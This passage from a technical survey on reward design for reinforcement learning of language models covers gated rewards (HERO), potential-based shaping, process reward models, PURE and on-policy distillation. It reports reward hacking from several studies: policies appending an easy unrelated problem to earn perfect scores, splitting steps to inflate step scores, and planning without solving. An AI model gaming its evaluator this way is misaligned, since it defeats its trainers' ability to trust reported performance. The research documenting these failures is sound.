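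Suppose the policy writes four responses, two of which pass, and the reward model scores a failing response highest. The last three columns show the GRPO advantages under HERO, the verifier alone and the reward model alone.

| Response | Verdict | Raw score | HERO reward | HERO | Verifier only | Reward model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 6 | 1.05 | +1.09 | +1.00 | +0.56 |
| B | pass | 3 | 0.95 | +0.90 | +1.00 | −0.56 |
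| C | fail | 8 | 0.05 | −0.90 | −1.00 | +1.30 |
| D | fail | 1 | −0.05 | −1.09 | −1.00 | −1.30 |

Training on the reward model alone would reinforce the wrong response C the most and make the correct response B less likely. Under HERO, C's high score only makes training discourage it slightly less than D. A response that is alone in its class gets the lowest reward in its range, so a single passing response among many failing ones gets 0.95.

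HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight,

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + e^(−k(σ_u − σ̄))),

where σ_u is the standard deviation of the raw scores for that prompt and σ̄ is its running average across prompts. With w_min = 0.5, w_max = 2 and k = 5, a prompt with an average spread gets a weight of 1.25. If the spread is one point above average the weight is 1.99, and if it is one point below, 0.51. (The paper's appendix gives 0.4, 3 and 6 for the three constants.) Tao and colleagues reason that a wide spread marks a difficult prompt with more to teach. It could also mean that the reward model is erratic on that prompt, and the formula treats both cases alike.

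### When every response fails

HERO is most useful when the verdicts are unanimous. Suppose the verifier had failed all four responses above, with the same raw scores:

| Response | Raw score | HERO reward | Advantage, dividing by the standard deviation | Advantage, not dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.02 | +0.56 | +0.02 |
| B | 3 | −0.02 | −0.56 | −0.02 |
| C | 8 | 0.05 | +1.30 | +0.05 |
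| D | 1 | −0.05 | −1.30 | −0.05 |

With GRPO's usual division, these are exactly the advantages of training on the reward model alone. HERO's rescaling only shifts the scores and multiplies them by a constant. Subtracting the group mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the constant, which includes α, so setting α to 0.05, 0.2 or 0.001 makes no practical difference. The same happens with β when all responses pass. The gap between C and D is 0.20 when two other responses pass and 2.60 when all four fail, so the reward model has thirteen times as much influence on these two responses when the verifier doesn't distinguish any of the four. Without the division, the gap is 0.10 in both cases.

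It is unclear whether this happened in the HERO experiments. Tao and colleagues say they used GRPO but do not give its advantage formula. They ran it in the verl library, whose documentation page, *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, presents turning the division off as a departure from standard GRPO. Their published settings list no such change, so they probably divided. But then the prompt weight should have had almost no effect, because it multiplies every reward in a group equally and the division cancels it too. Yet they report that accuracy rose with the weight, from 60.8% to 62.0% on the standard benchmarks and from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math. Perhaps they turned the division off or applied the weight after it, or the improvement may have been chance.

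The question matters because dividing by the standard deviation has caused trouble in other projects. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks and added a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. With coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the largest advantages were always between 7 and 9, and the agents ended up succeeding on at most 1% of tasks. Removing only the division restored performance to the level reached without the extra reward. Wang used a rule rather than a reward model to score the predictions, and standardised rewards across all the steps of several attempts, which allows larger advantages than HERO's groups do. However, the coefficient cancels in the same way in both methods.

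Noise alone can also make training fail. In *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025), the rewards within some groups differed only by sampling noise, with a variance of about 0.00001. GRPO's division by the standard deviation made this noise as large as a real signal, and training failed until the researchers dropped the division and only subtracted the mean. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) likewise found that dropping the division helped with dense, noisy rewards and made little difference with sparse, noise-free ones. Without the division, HERO would still stretch meaningless differences, because it always maps the lowest and highest scores to the ends of the range, but α would then limit their effect.

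### Results

Tao and colleagues built three training sets of 2,000 problems each from OpenMathReasoning, a public collection. The easy-to-verify set contained problems for which a generated answer had passed the verifier, the hard-to-verify set contained those for which it had failed, and the mixed set took 1,000 from each. An answer can fail because it is wrong or because its format is awkward, so the hard-to-verify problems may also have been harder to solve.

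The experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base and a non-Qwen model, OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, each trained after supervised fine-tuning on its own correct answers. The verifier was math_verify and the reward model was AceMath-7B-RM, whose error rates both appear in the previous section. A program graded the four easy-to-verify tests: MATH-500, AMC, Minerva and Olympiad. A language model graded the two hard-to-verify tests, HardVerify-Math and about 750 problems from TextBookReasoning, by comparing each answer with the reference. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

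| Training set | Reward | Qwen3, easy tests | Qwen3, hard tests | OctoThinker, easy tests | OctoThinker, hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | – | 48.2 | 47.1 | 33.3 | 27.0 |
| Easy to verify | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 | 38.1 | 28.7 |
| | Verifier | 58.3 | 57.1 | 37.6 | 30.3 |
| | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 | 40.1 | 32.6 |
| Hard to verify | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 | 35.4 | 30.9 |
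| | Verifier | 47.4 | 54.2 | 34.6 | 27.8 |
| | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 | 41.0 | 34.6 |
| Mixed | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 | 35.6 | 30.1 |
| | Verifier | 56.1 | 58.9 | 35.4 | 28.2 |
| | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 | 40.2 | 33.2 |

HERO has the highest average in all twelve comparisons, and the OctoThinker results make it unlikely that the gains are specific to Qwen. Tao and colleagues also report that in Qwen3's easy-to-verify run, HERO exceeded 80% on MATH-500 by step 30, while training on the verifier alone took about 300 steps to do so.

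With Qwen3, HERO beats the better of the two single rewards by 3.7 points on the easy tests and 9.2 on the hard ones after training on the easy-to-verify set, but by only 1.7 and 2.3 points after training on the hard-to-verify set. Tao and colleagues explain that the verifier rarely passes anything on the harder set, so many groups consist entirely of fails. If their version of GRPO divided by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, HERO was close to plain reward-model training for much of the run.

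Training on reward-model scores alone can fail badly on hard-to-verify problems. In a separate set of training curves, the average reward on these problems rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps and later peaked above 40. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. Training was stable on easy-to-verify problems. The table nevertheless shows respectable scores for reward-model training on the hard set, which must come from a checkpoint before the collapse or from another run. For Qwen3, the four easy-test scores after training on the hard set are also identical to those for the mixed set, probably because of a copying error. The reward-model rows are therefore an unreliable baseline.

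HERO's lead on the hard tests also depends on which verifier it is compared with. Tao and colleagues replaced math_verify with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary language model prompted to return a pass or fail. After easy-to-verify training, this raised Qwen3's hard-test average from 57.1% to 62.5%, more than half the way to HERO's 66.3%. After training on the mixed set, the average was 63.3%, compared with 64.1% for HERO. A better pass/fail check can therefore produce much of this improvement without any dense reward. On the easy tests, however, easy-to-verify training with the Qwen2.5 verifier led to no higher a score than with math_verify, and HERO kept a lead of almost four points.

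### Which parts of HERO matter

Tao and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, using Qwen3 and the easy-to-verify training set. The hard-to-verify figures here cover only HardVerify-Math, so the full method's score is 73.2% rather than its two-test average of 66.3%.

| Version | Easy tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Full HERO, α = β = 0.05 | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| Graded rewards for fails only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
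| Graded rewards for passes only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| No graded rewards | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Range widened to 0.1 | 60.3 | 69.8 |
| Range widened to 0.2 | 59.4 | 68.6 |
| No prompt weight | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Reward model with 72 billion parameters | 62.8 | 71.4 |

Using reward-model scores to grade failed responses helped more than using them to grade passing ones. This fits the idea that a dense reward is most useful when the policy gets everything wrong, although the experiment did not separate groups whose responses all passed or all failed from groups with both. On the mixed training set, a score range of 0.1 worked better than 0.05 (58.8% against 56.4% accuracy on the easy tests), and widening it to 0.2 lowered accuracy slightly.

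Many of these differences are too small to interpret. HardVerify-Math has 250 problems and the policy answered each one once, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about three points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about four. The increase from 62.2% to 73.2% is probably real, but the effect of the prompt weight and the difference between the two reward models could easily be due to chance. The easy-test scores are averages over eight random seeds for sampling answers, but the paper reports no repeated training runs.

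Using a reward model ten times larger made no clear difference, though it should rank responses better. The smaller model may already have been good enough, or much of the benefit may come from giving any signal to groups whose responses all pass or all fail. Shuffling the reward model's scores within each class would distinguish these explanations, but Tao and colleagues did not run that control.

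### Stricter and looser gates

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, use a stricter gate for programming problems. Their method, earlier known as Posterior-GRPO, has a reward model score the policy's reasoning between 0 and 1, but counts the score only if the program passes every test:

R = format reward + test result + (test result × reasoning score).

The format reward and the test result are each 0 or 1. To train the reward model, Fan and colleagues had a larger language model write a piece of reasoning, then improved and deliberately flawed versions of it. The reward model learned to score the better version in each pair higher. On a benchmark of 219 manually checked pairs, it chose the better reasoning only 62.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

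This fairly weak evaluator still improved results. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 50.4% across several coding benchmarks before training, 54.9% after GRPO with the test results alone, and 58.5% with the gated reasoning score. A similar experiment on mathematics raised the average from 48.0% to 51.5%. The MATH-500 score did not change, and the gain on AIME 2024 was two problems out of 30. All the policies were Qwen models.

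Fan and colleagues also compared three ways of including the reasoning score over the first 500 training steps. Adding it for every program gave the worst results. The score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while coding performance stagnated. Multiplying the score by the fraction of tests passed did better, but not as well as the strict gate.

HERO, by contrast, gained more from scoring failing responses than from scoring passing ones, perhaps because of the size of its bonus. Under plain addition, a failing program with perfect reasoning gets the same reward as a passing program with a reasoning score of zero, whereas HERO keeps the two at least 0.9 apart. In groups where every response fails, this difference disappears if GRPO divides by the standard deviation, since the reward model alone then determines the direction of the update under both methods. HERO therefore also risks the stagnation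 that Fan and colleagues observed. Their gate avoids this risk by giving no reward for reasoning in such groups, so the policy learns nothing from problems it never solves.

Strict gates and HERO both distinguish among responses that pass, but HERO does so only slightly in mixed groups, where A and B in the example differ by just 0.20. *SLIC* (2026), on training small models to optimise analog circuits, instead standardises validity and performance separately and then combines the two advantages. It compares performance only among the designs that the simulator could measure. Applied to the four responses above with equal weights, this method would give A +2, B 0, and C and D −1 each. It separates the two correct responses much more, but B gets no reinforcement even though it is correct. That may suit circuits, where a simulator measures performance, but it is riskier when the ranking comes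 from a reward model that is often wrong.

Verma's gate is looser because it opens gradually as the answer improves. It multiplies the behaviour terms by f × σ(f), where f is a correctness score between 0 and 1 and σ is the logistic function. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for one that is half right and 0.73 for a perfect one. An almost correct answer still gets some credit for good behaviour. But Verma notes that if the policy scores zero on nearly every attempt, the behaviour terms are nearly always multiplied by 0.

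### Which assumptions the gate removes

When a group contains both passing and failing responses, HERO relaxes two of RLHF's assumptions: that the policy cannot learn to produce overrated responses, and that the reward model does not share the policy's mistakes. A wrong answer that the verifier catches receives at most α, however highly the reward model scores it. Both assumptions apply fully when every response fails. They also still apply among passing responses, where the reward model could, for example, favour longer solutions over equally correct short ones.

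HERO rescales every set of scores to the same range, so the overall size of score differences within a class no longer has to be meaningful. The prompt weight makes it matter again, because it uses the raw spread of scores to measure how much the model can learn from a prompt.

The reward model must still rank responses correctly among the passes and among the fails, even after training has changed the responses. Tao and colleagues tested AceMath-7B-RM on rollouts from one step of easy-to-verify training. The chance that it scored a random pass above a random fail was 92% in the median group and averaged 79% across groups. In 13.7% of groups, it did little better or worse than guessing. This test compares passes with fails, so it does not measure how well the reward model ranks wrong answers against each other, which HERO relies on when every response fails.

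The gate also makes the method depend more heavily on the verifier. If C in the first example was correct but the verifier rejected it because of its format, HERO gives it an advantage of −0.90 instead of −1.00, which hardly corrects the error. The reward model can give such an answer a positive advantage only in an all-fail group, where it gets +1.30, but a wrong answer with the same score would get the same advantage.

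## Rewarding the steps of a response

HERO and the gated rewards still give each response a single score, so a correct step in a failed solution gets the same advantage as the mistake that ruined it. Scoring each step separately should help. But step scores also influence how many steps the policy writes and what kind of steps they are, and most of the failures in this section come from that side effect.

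### Potential-based shaping

Long before language models, researchers gave learning agents extra rewards on the way to a distant goal, a practice known as *reward shaping*. These rewards can easily backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng et al., 1999) recalls an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles because it earned rewards for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away.

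Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Their method uses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives every state a number. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus everything the policy has written so far. A step that takes the policy from state s to state s′ earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

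where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to any reward leaves the best policy unchanged. With γ = 1, the usual choice for language models, a bicycle that returns to its starting point has gained exactly as much potential as it has lost, so circling earns nothing.

The proof for γ = 1 is short. Let step t take the policy from state s₍ₜ₋₁₎ to state sₜ, and let the response end in state s_T. The extra rewards from step t to the end add up to

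[Φ(sₜ) − Φ(s₍ₜ₋₁₎)] + [Φ(s₍ₜ₊₁₎) − Φ(sₜ)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₍T₋₁₎)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₍ₜ₋₁₎),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If every finished response has a potential of zero, and R is the pass/fail reward at the end, the total reward from step t onwards is R − Φ(s₍ₜ₋₁₎). The policy had already reached s₍ₜ₋₁₎ when it chose step t, so the amount subtracted is the same whatever it writes next. The potential therefore acts only as a baseline, which affects the noise in the updates but not their expected direction.

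Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of success at 50% before a three-step solution begins, 70% after the first step and 20% after the second. Using these estimates as potentials gives:

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward | Total from here on, if the answer is right | Total from here on, if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
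| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

At every step, a right answer is worth one point more than a wrong one. If the evaluator misjudged the second step and gave it 0.9 instead of 0.2, the extra reward for step 2 would rise from −0.5 to +0.2, and the extra reward for step 3 would fall from −0.2 to −0.9. The totals for steps 1 and 2 would stay the same, but the total for step 3 would drop by 0.7 whether the answer is right or wrong.

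A learned potential can therefore be wrong without changing which policy is best. It can misrank responses, overrate some, or share the policy's blind spots, and violating the four assumptions that RLHF makes about its reward model then affects only the speed of learning. A potential close to the true chance of success reduces noise, as PPO's value model does, while a bad one adds noise. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for algorithms that learn a value for each action, shaping with a potential produces the same updates as starting from different initial values. The potential then acts as an initial guess that later experience can correct.

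This safe form of shaping does not help the policy learn from problems it never solves. If R is always zero, the total from step t onwards is −Φ(s₍ₜ₋₁₎) whatever the policy writes at step t, so the expected update is zero, just as it is without shaping. Under GRPO with one total per response, shaping has no effect even on problems that the policy sometimes solves, because it shifts every rollout's total by the same Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group mean removes that shift. To learn from problems where every attempt fails, a trainer has to let the evaluator's score for a step affect the update regardless of the final outcome, for example by crediting each step only with its own change in potential. The evaluator's errors can then mislead the policy again.

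### Adding raw step scores

The simplest alternative is to score each step between 0 and 1 and add the scores to the final reward. Suppose every step scores 0.8. A correct three-step solution earns 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, and a wrong six-step solution earns 0 + 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. The step scores don't cancel, so the policy can earn more by writing more steps than by getting the answer right.

The zero point of the scores also matters when a trainer adds up step scores. In ordinary RLHF, adding a constant to every score for a prompt makes no difference. With summed step scores, adding 0.1 to each score gives the policy an extra 0.1 for every step. If every step scores 0.8, subtracting 0.9 makes each step worth −0.1, so the shortest answer gets the highest total. Ng and colleagues showed more generally that for any extra reward that is not a difference of potentials, there is some task in which it changes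 the best policy.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) offers a partial repair. Its "Delta" rule pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. These differences cancel in the same way as potentials, and the total reward for a token in step k comes to

α × (score of step k) + (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0),

where α sets the weight of the step scores. The last step gets only the correctness term. Adding steps no longer pays, because the scores of later steps drop out. However, the score that remains belongs to the step the policy has just written, whereas potential-based shaping leaves only the potential of the state before it. A step that the evaluator overrates therefore still becomes more probable.

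### Spreading one score over the tokens

Step scores usually need an evaluator trained on more detailed labels than RLHF collects. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for these labels by using an ordinary reward model's attention weights, which add up to one and determine how much each token contributes to the model's output. Its method, Attention Based Credit (ABC), averages the weights in the model's last layer and gives each token the corresponding share of the response's score. If a four-token response scores 4 and the weights are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the tokens receive 0.4, 2.4, 0.8 and 0.4. The reward model already computes the weights, so the method adds almost no computation.

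Chan and colleagues tested ABC on three tasks, from writing positive film reviews with GPT-2 to single-turn dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared it with ordinary RLHF and with spreading the score evenly over all tokens. The average reward during training was:

| Task | ABC | Score at the end only | Score spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
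| Summaries | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

On dialogue, spreading the score evenly achieved most of the gain, although it doesn't show which tokens mattered. When the experimenters forced the film reviews to be longer, ordinary RLHF became unstable and often lost a good policy it had found, while all the methods that reward every token stayed stable. Part of the benefit therefore comes from making returns easier for the value model to predict. A language-model judge preferred ABC's dialogue responses to those from ordinary RLHF 69% of the time. *RED* (2024), a later method that redistributes a reward model's score over tokens, also improved on sparse rewards in question answering and summarisation.

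Chan and colleagues argue that ABC preserves the best policy because it is a form of potential-based shaping. Their potential, however, is the final score multiplied by the attention share of the tokens so far, so it ends at the full score instead of zero, and adding it doubles the total reward. Doubling it still ranks complete responses in the same order, and in practice they mix the two rewards so that the total stays the same. But the potential does not act as a baseline. In the example, the rewards still to come are 4 at the first token and 0.4 at the last, so the last token gets a tenth of the credit even if it decided the outcome. The attention weights also depend on the finished response, while the shaping theorem requires a potential that depends only on the text so far.

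ABC also gives every token in a response a reward of the same sign, so it cannot reward one half of an answer and penalise the other. It divides a single judgement among the tokens, so any errors in that judgement carry over to the token rewards.

### Where step labels come from

A *process reward model* scores each step separately, given the problem and the steps before it. Training one requires labelled steps, which developers have obtained in several ways.

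The most direct way to find out whether a step is correct is to ask people. PRM800K, the best-known collection of such judgements, contains about 800,000 of them, but they cover only 12,000 problems.

A second approach needs only the final answers. A language model continues the solution several times from each step, and the step's label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Suppose six of eight continuations succeed after step 1, five after step 2 and none after step 3. The labels are 0.75, 0.63 and 0, which suggests that step 3 contains the mistake. At eight continuations per step, labelling a ten-step solution takes 80 continuations.

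Liu and colleagues point out that people label whether a step is correct, while continuations estimate its *value*, meaning how likely it is to lead to the right answer. A slip gets a high value if the model often notices and fixes it, and a correct step in a very hard problem gets a low one. Unlike correctness labels, value labels are natural potentials, because they estimate the chance of success from the text so far. However, they seem to be weaker when used directly as scores. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) cites a comparison in which process reward models trained on value labels generalised worse than those trained on labels from people or a language-model judge.

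Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, used such a judge without giving it the reference answers. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each of about 64,000 solutions 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label of each step. The voted labels matched the researchers' own on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. A process reward model trained on the voted labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, compared with 66.4 for one trained with a judge that had seen the reference answers. Rahman and colleagues think that seeing the reference answer can lead the judge to approve flawed steps that happen to reach the right result.

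PRIME, a 2025 method by Cui and colleagues, avoids step labels altogether. It trains a second language model π_φ alongside the policy and defines the reward of each token as

β log(π_φ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)).

Training adjusts π_φ so that the sum of these rewards is high for responses that pass the verifier and low for those that fail. If β = 0.05 and a token has a probability of 0.4 under π_φ and 0.2 under the reference model, its reward is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. The step rewards are *implicit* because π_φ learns only from the outcomes of whole responses, and the formula divides the total reward among the tokens. (Methods that use a teacher replace π_φ with a stronger model, as the next section describes.) Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, object that PRIME still relies heavily on a verifier. Rahman and colleagues list PRIME's published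 average on six mathematics benchmarks as 43.6%, compared with 43.9% for their own run with a verifier alone, but the two projects used different training setups.

### Summing the scores or taking the lowest

Developers first used process reward models to choose among finished answers. They usually ranked each answer by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can spoil a solution. Reinforcement learning normally sums rewards instead. Cheng and colleagues blame this mismatch for much of the reward hacking with process reward models, and their method, PURE, uses the minimum in training as well. If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w gets that score as its total reward, and later steps get zero.

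In practice they use a smooth version, which multiplies each score rᵢ by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

The trainer then adds up the new scores as usual. As T approaches zero, the result approaches the exact minimum. The table shows the scores for a wrong solution from one of their training runs, before the trainer subtracts a baseline. Its first three steps only discuss how to approach the problem, and the other six try to solve it.

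| Step | Score | Sum from here on | Exact minimum | Smooth version, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
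| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

The scores are reasonable, with negative values for the wrong steps. Adding them up still strongly reinforces the planning steps and discourages all the others, including the correct steps 4 and 6. In the experiments, policies trained on the sum learned to plan without solving anything. The smooth minimum makes every step less likely, as a failed verifier check would, and puts most of the penalty on the first mistake.

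Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models with a process reward model built from PRM800K. Training on the sum of the process rewards collapsed almost immediately. When they used the minimum instead, process rewards alone matched training on a verifier in about 30% as many training steps. Supplementing the process rewards with 10% verifiable rewards produced the best policy, which averaged 53.3% across five mathematics benchmarks.

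The minimum step score lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, and it favours answers with few steps because every additional step is another chance of a low score. Some of the policies shrank their answers to a single step or none, and PURE's baseline is designed partly to prevent this. In some runs the verifier also failed by passing long, repetitive responses, and training then collapsed within five updates.

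### Appended problems, extra steps and single steps

Rahman and colleagues documented how a policy exploits different ways of using the same evaluator. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO against 14-billion-parameter process reward models. These models write a verdict on each step and then one on the whole solution, and the best of them also explains its verdict on each step.

The first reward used only the evaluator's final verdict. Without checks on the format of the response, the training reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell almost to zero. The policy had learned to attempt the given problem and then solve an easy, unrelated one. In one example, it answered 2.5 to a question about a morning walk whose correct answer was 204. It then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and the evaluator gave the response a perfect score. An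 evaluator trained to judge only the final answer worked until about step 400 and then failed suddenly. Requiring a single marked answer with nothing after it prevented the exploit.

Next, they added the share of steps judged correct:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × final verdict.

Rewarding the share of steps that are correct gives the policy an incentive to split easy steps. If one of five steps is wrong, the share is 4/5, or 0.80. Writing each of the four correct steps as two raises it to 8/9, or 0.89, without fixing the error. During training, the number of steps and the reward rose together. The policy solved one problem in 19 steps after 80 updates and in 39 steps after 270, with the same correct answer both times.

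A third design divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so that long solutions could not earn more reward. The policy learned to put its whole solution in one step, which earned the full reward if the evaluator approved it. Rahman and colleagues used penalties on the number of steps to control this.

The design that used step verdicts best, called *selective advantage*, starts from the advantage based on the final verdict and sets it to zero wherever the step verdict disagrees. It never adds up step scores. Training therefore does not reinforce wrong steps in successful solutions or discourage correct steps in failed ones. This design averaged 44.0% on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone and 38% for a verifier with the reference answers. It still needed a penalty on steps, because without one the policy wrote solutions so long that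 the evaluator missed most of the errors, and filtering by step verdicts stopped having any effect.

Rewarding the policy with the best process reward model's final verdict gave an average of 47.4% across six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the verifier. A control run with random rewards did not improve. The result is encouraging for problems without reference answers, although it comes from one policy in the Qwen family and part of it depends on single AIME questions. The step-by-step reasoning made the evaluator a better judge of whole solutions, but the policy received only one number per response, so the result is weaker evidence for dense rewards.

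### Process reward up, outcome reward down

Agents that use tools are a harder test of step rewards, since they may take dozens of turns before anyone can judge the result. Zhao and colleagues studied this in film trailer editing, training Qwen3.5-9B on 716 tasks from 43 films and testing it on 81 tasks from six others. The tasks were choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and making the "Fine Cut", which adds dialogue, music and transitions.

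Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each turn three times. A turn earned +1 for useful new information or verified progress, 0 for routine work and −1 for an error. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, or a fixed rule, or both, scored the finished edit, depending on the task. The advantage of turn t in rollout i was

Aᵢₜ = (outcome advantage of rollout i) + λ × (process advantage of turn t),

where the process advantage compares the turn with the same-numbered turn in other rollouts of the same task. The trainers ran 50 updates with λ = 0 and 50 with λ = 0.5. With λ = 0.5, the process reward kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after update 30.

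In a third run, they kept λ at 0.5 until update 20 and then reduced it to zero over ten updates:

λ(u) = 0.5 × [1 − (u − 20)/10]³ for updates u between 20 and 30.

The weight drops quickly, to 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. In the table, scores run from 0 to 1, and "cut off" is the share of rollouts that ran out of turns or tokens.

| Training | Average score | Fine Cut score | Turns | Tool calls | Cut off |
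|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Process weight fixed at 0.5 | 0.334 | 0.239 | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Process weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 0.293 | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

The policy with the fixed weight inspected more footage and reasoned at greater length, but it often failed to submit a result. It scored 0.482 on choosing shots, below the untrained model's 0.657 and close to the 0.478 an agent would get by selecting every shot. The judge's scoring rules may partly explain this. Looking at new footage can earn +1, while writing the output file counts as routine work and earns 0, so when some rollouts inspect footage at a given turn and others finish, the process advantage favours more inspection.

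Reducing the weight to zero kept much of the early benefit. On Fine Cut, the score was 45% higher than with the outcome reward alone, while on the other three tasks the two methods averaged nearly the same (0.568 and 0.559). Zhao and colleagues suggest that Fine Cut gains more because its rollouts mix good and bad turns. A single advantage for the whole rollout is least accurate in such cases. The judge rated 17% of the untrained model's Fine Cut turns as positive and 36% as negative, whereas negative turns were rare in the other tasks.

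The study also tested self-distillation, which gives every token its own target. The average score was 0.277 when the self-teacher was given reference answers and 0.044 when it was given suggestions for each turn, so this even denser signal did not help.

The measured size of the gain may be unreliable. The trainers ran each method once, and they chose the window from update 20 to update 30 after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong. Fine Cut has only 26 test tasks. The judge that scored them also supplied the outcome reward in training, so a policy could score higher by learning what this judge rewards, without editing any better.

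### What the remedies cost

Reducing the process weight to zero works only if a good outcome reward can replace it. A verifier can provide that reward in mathematics, but for an essay or a film trailer the outcome evaluator is usually another learned model with its own errors. Timing also matters, because the policy loses useful guidance if the weight falls too early and will already have learned undesirable behavior if the weight falls too late. Finding the right timing may take a failed run first, as it did for the video editors. DeepSeek also limited how long R1 trained on a learned reward, but it used that reward in the last 400 steps, so no later phase could undo any damage.

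Judging requires a lot of computation. Each update in the video study used 128 rollouts of about 45 turns. With ten turns to a request and three votes on each, that comes to roughly 1,900 judge requests per update, each with up to 16 images. Once the weight reaches zero, training no longer needs these requests. Liu and colleagues add that evaluators that write out their reasoning respond more slowly, which delays every update.

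Format checks and step penalties take little computation, but someone has to discover each exploit before writing a rule against it. Step penalties may also discourage the long solutions that some hard problems need. Mixing in verifiable rewards, as PURE does, requires problems with known answers, and process reward models were partly meant to remove that requirement.

Another remedy is to keep retraining the evaluator as the policy changes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* while training language models to judge pairs of responses. In their tests, 20% to 30% of a judge's correct choices came with a flawed critique, so rewarding only the correct choice often reinforced bad reasoning. They added a bonus for critiques that matched a person's main points, but gave it only when the choice was also correct. Because human critiques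 are expensive, they trained a second model to predict the reward for examples without them, and updated it throughout training on the examples that had them. This worked nearly as well as using human critiques for every example.

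## A teacher's token probabilities as a reward

Process reward models usually need labelled steps. Scoring each token the policy writes by its probability under a stronger language model gives a finer signal and needs no labels. *On-policy distillation* is based on this idea, with the policy as the *student* and the stronger model as the *teacher*.

### How the student learns from its own text

Ordinary distillation trains the student on text that the teacher wrote. Every token is a target, so the signal is already dense, but the student only practises continuing the teacher's text. If it later makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a kind of text it never saw in training, and its errors can compound. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text instead:

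1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the prompt and response in a single pass and computes its next-token probabilities at every position. It writes nothing itself.
3. The trainer compares these probabilities with the student's and updates the student to bring them closer. The teacher stays fixed.

This reward requires no reference answer and no group of rollouts to compare. A prompt that the student fails every time still produces a signal, as does an unfinished response. But the signal does not measure whether the final answer is right.

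### From KL divergence to token advantages

Let h be the prompt plus everything the student has written so far, π the student and π_T the teacher. The KL divergence between their predictions for the next token is

KL(π‖π_T) = Σᵥ π(v | h) [log π(v | h) − log π_T(v | h)].

The first part of this sum, Σᵥ π(v | h) log π(v | h), is the negative of the student's *entropy* H(π), which measures how widely the student spreads its probability over different tokens. Reversing all the signs gives

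−KL(π‖π_T) = Σᵥ π(v | h) log π_T(v | h) + H(π).

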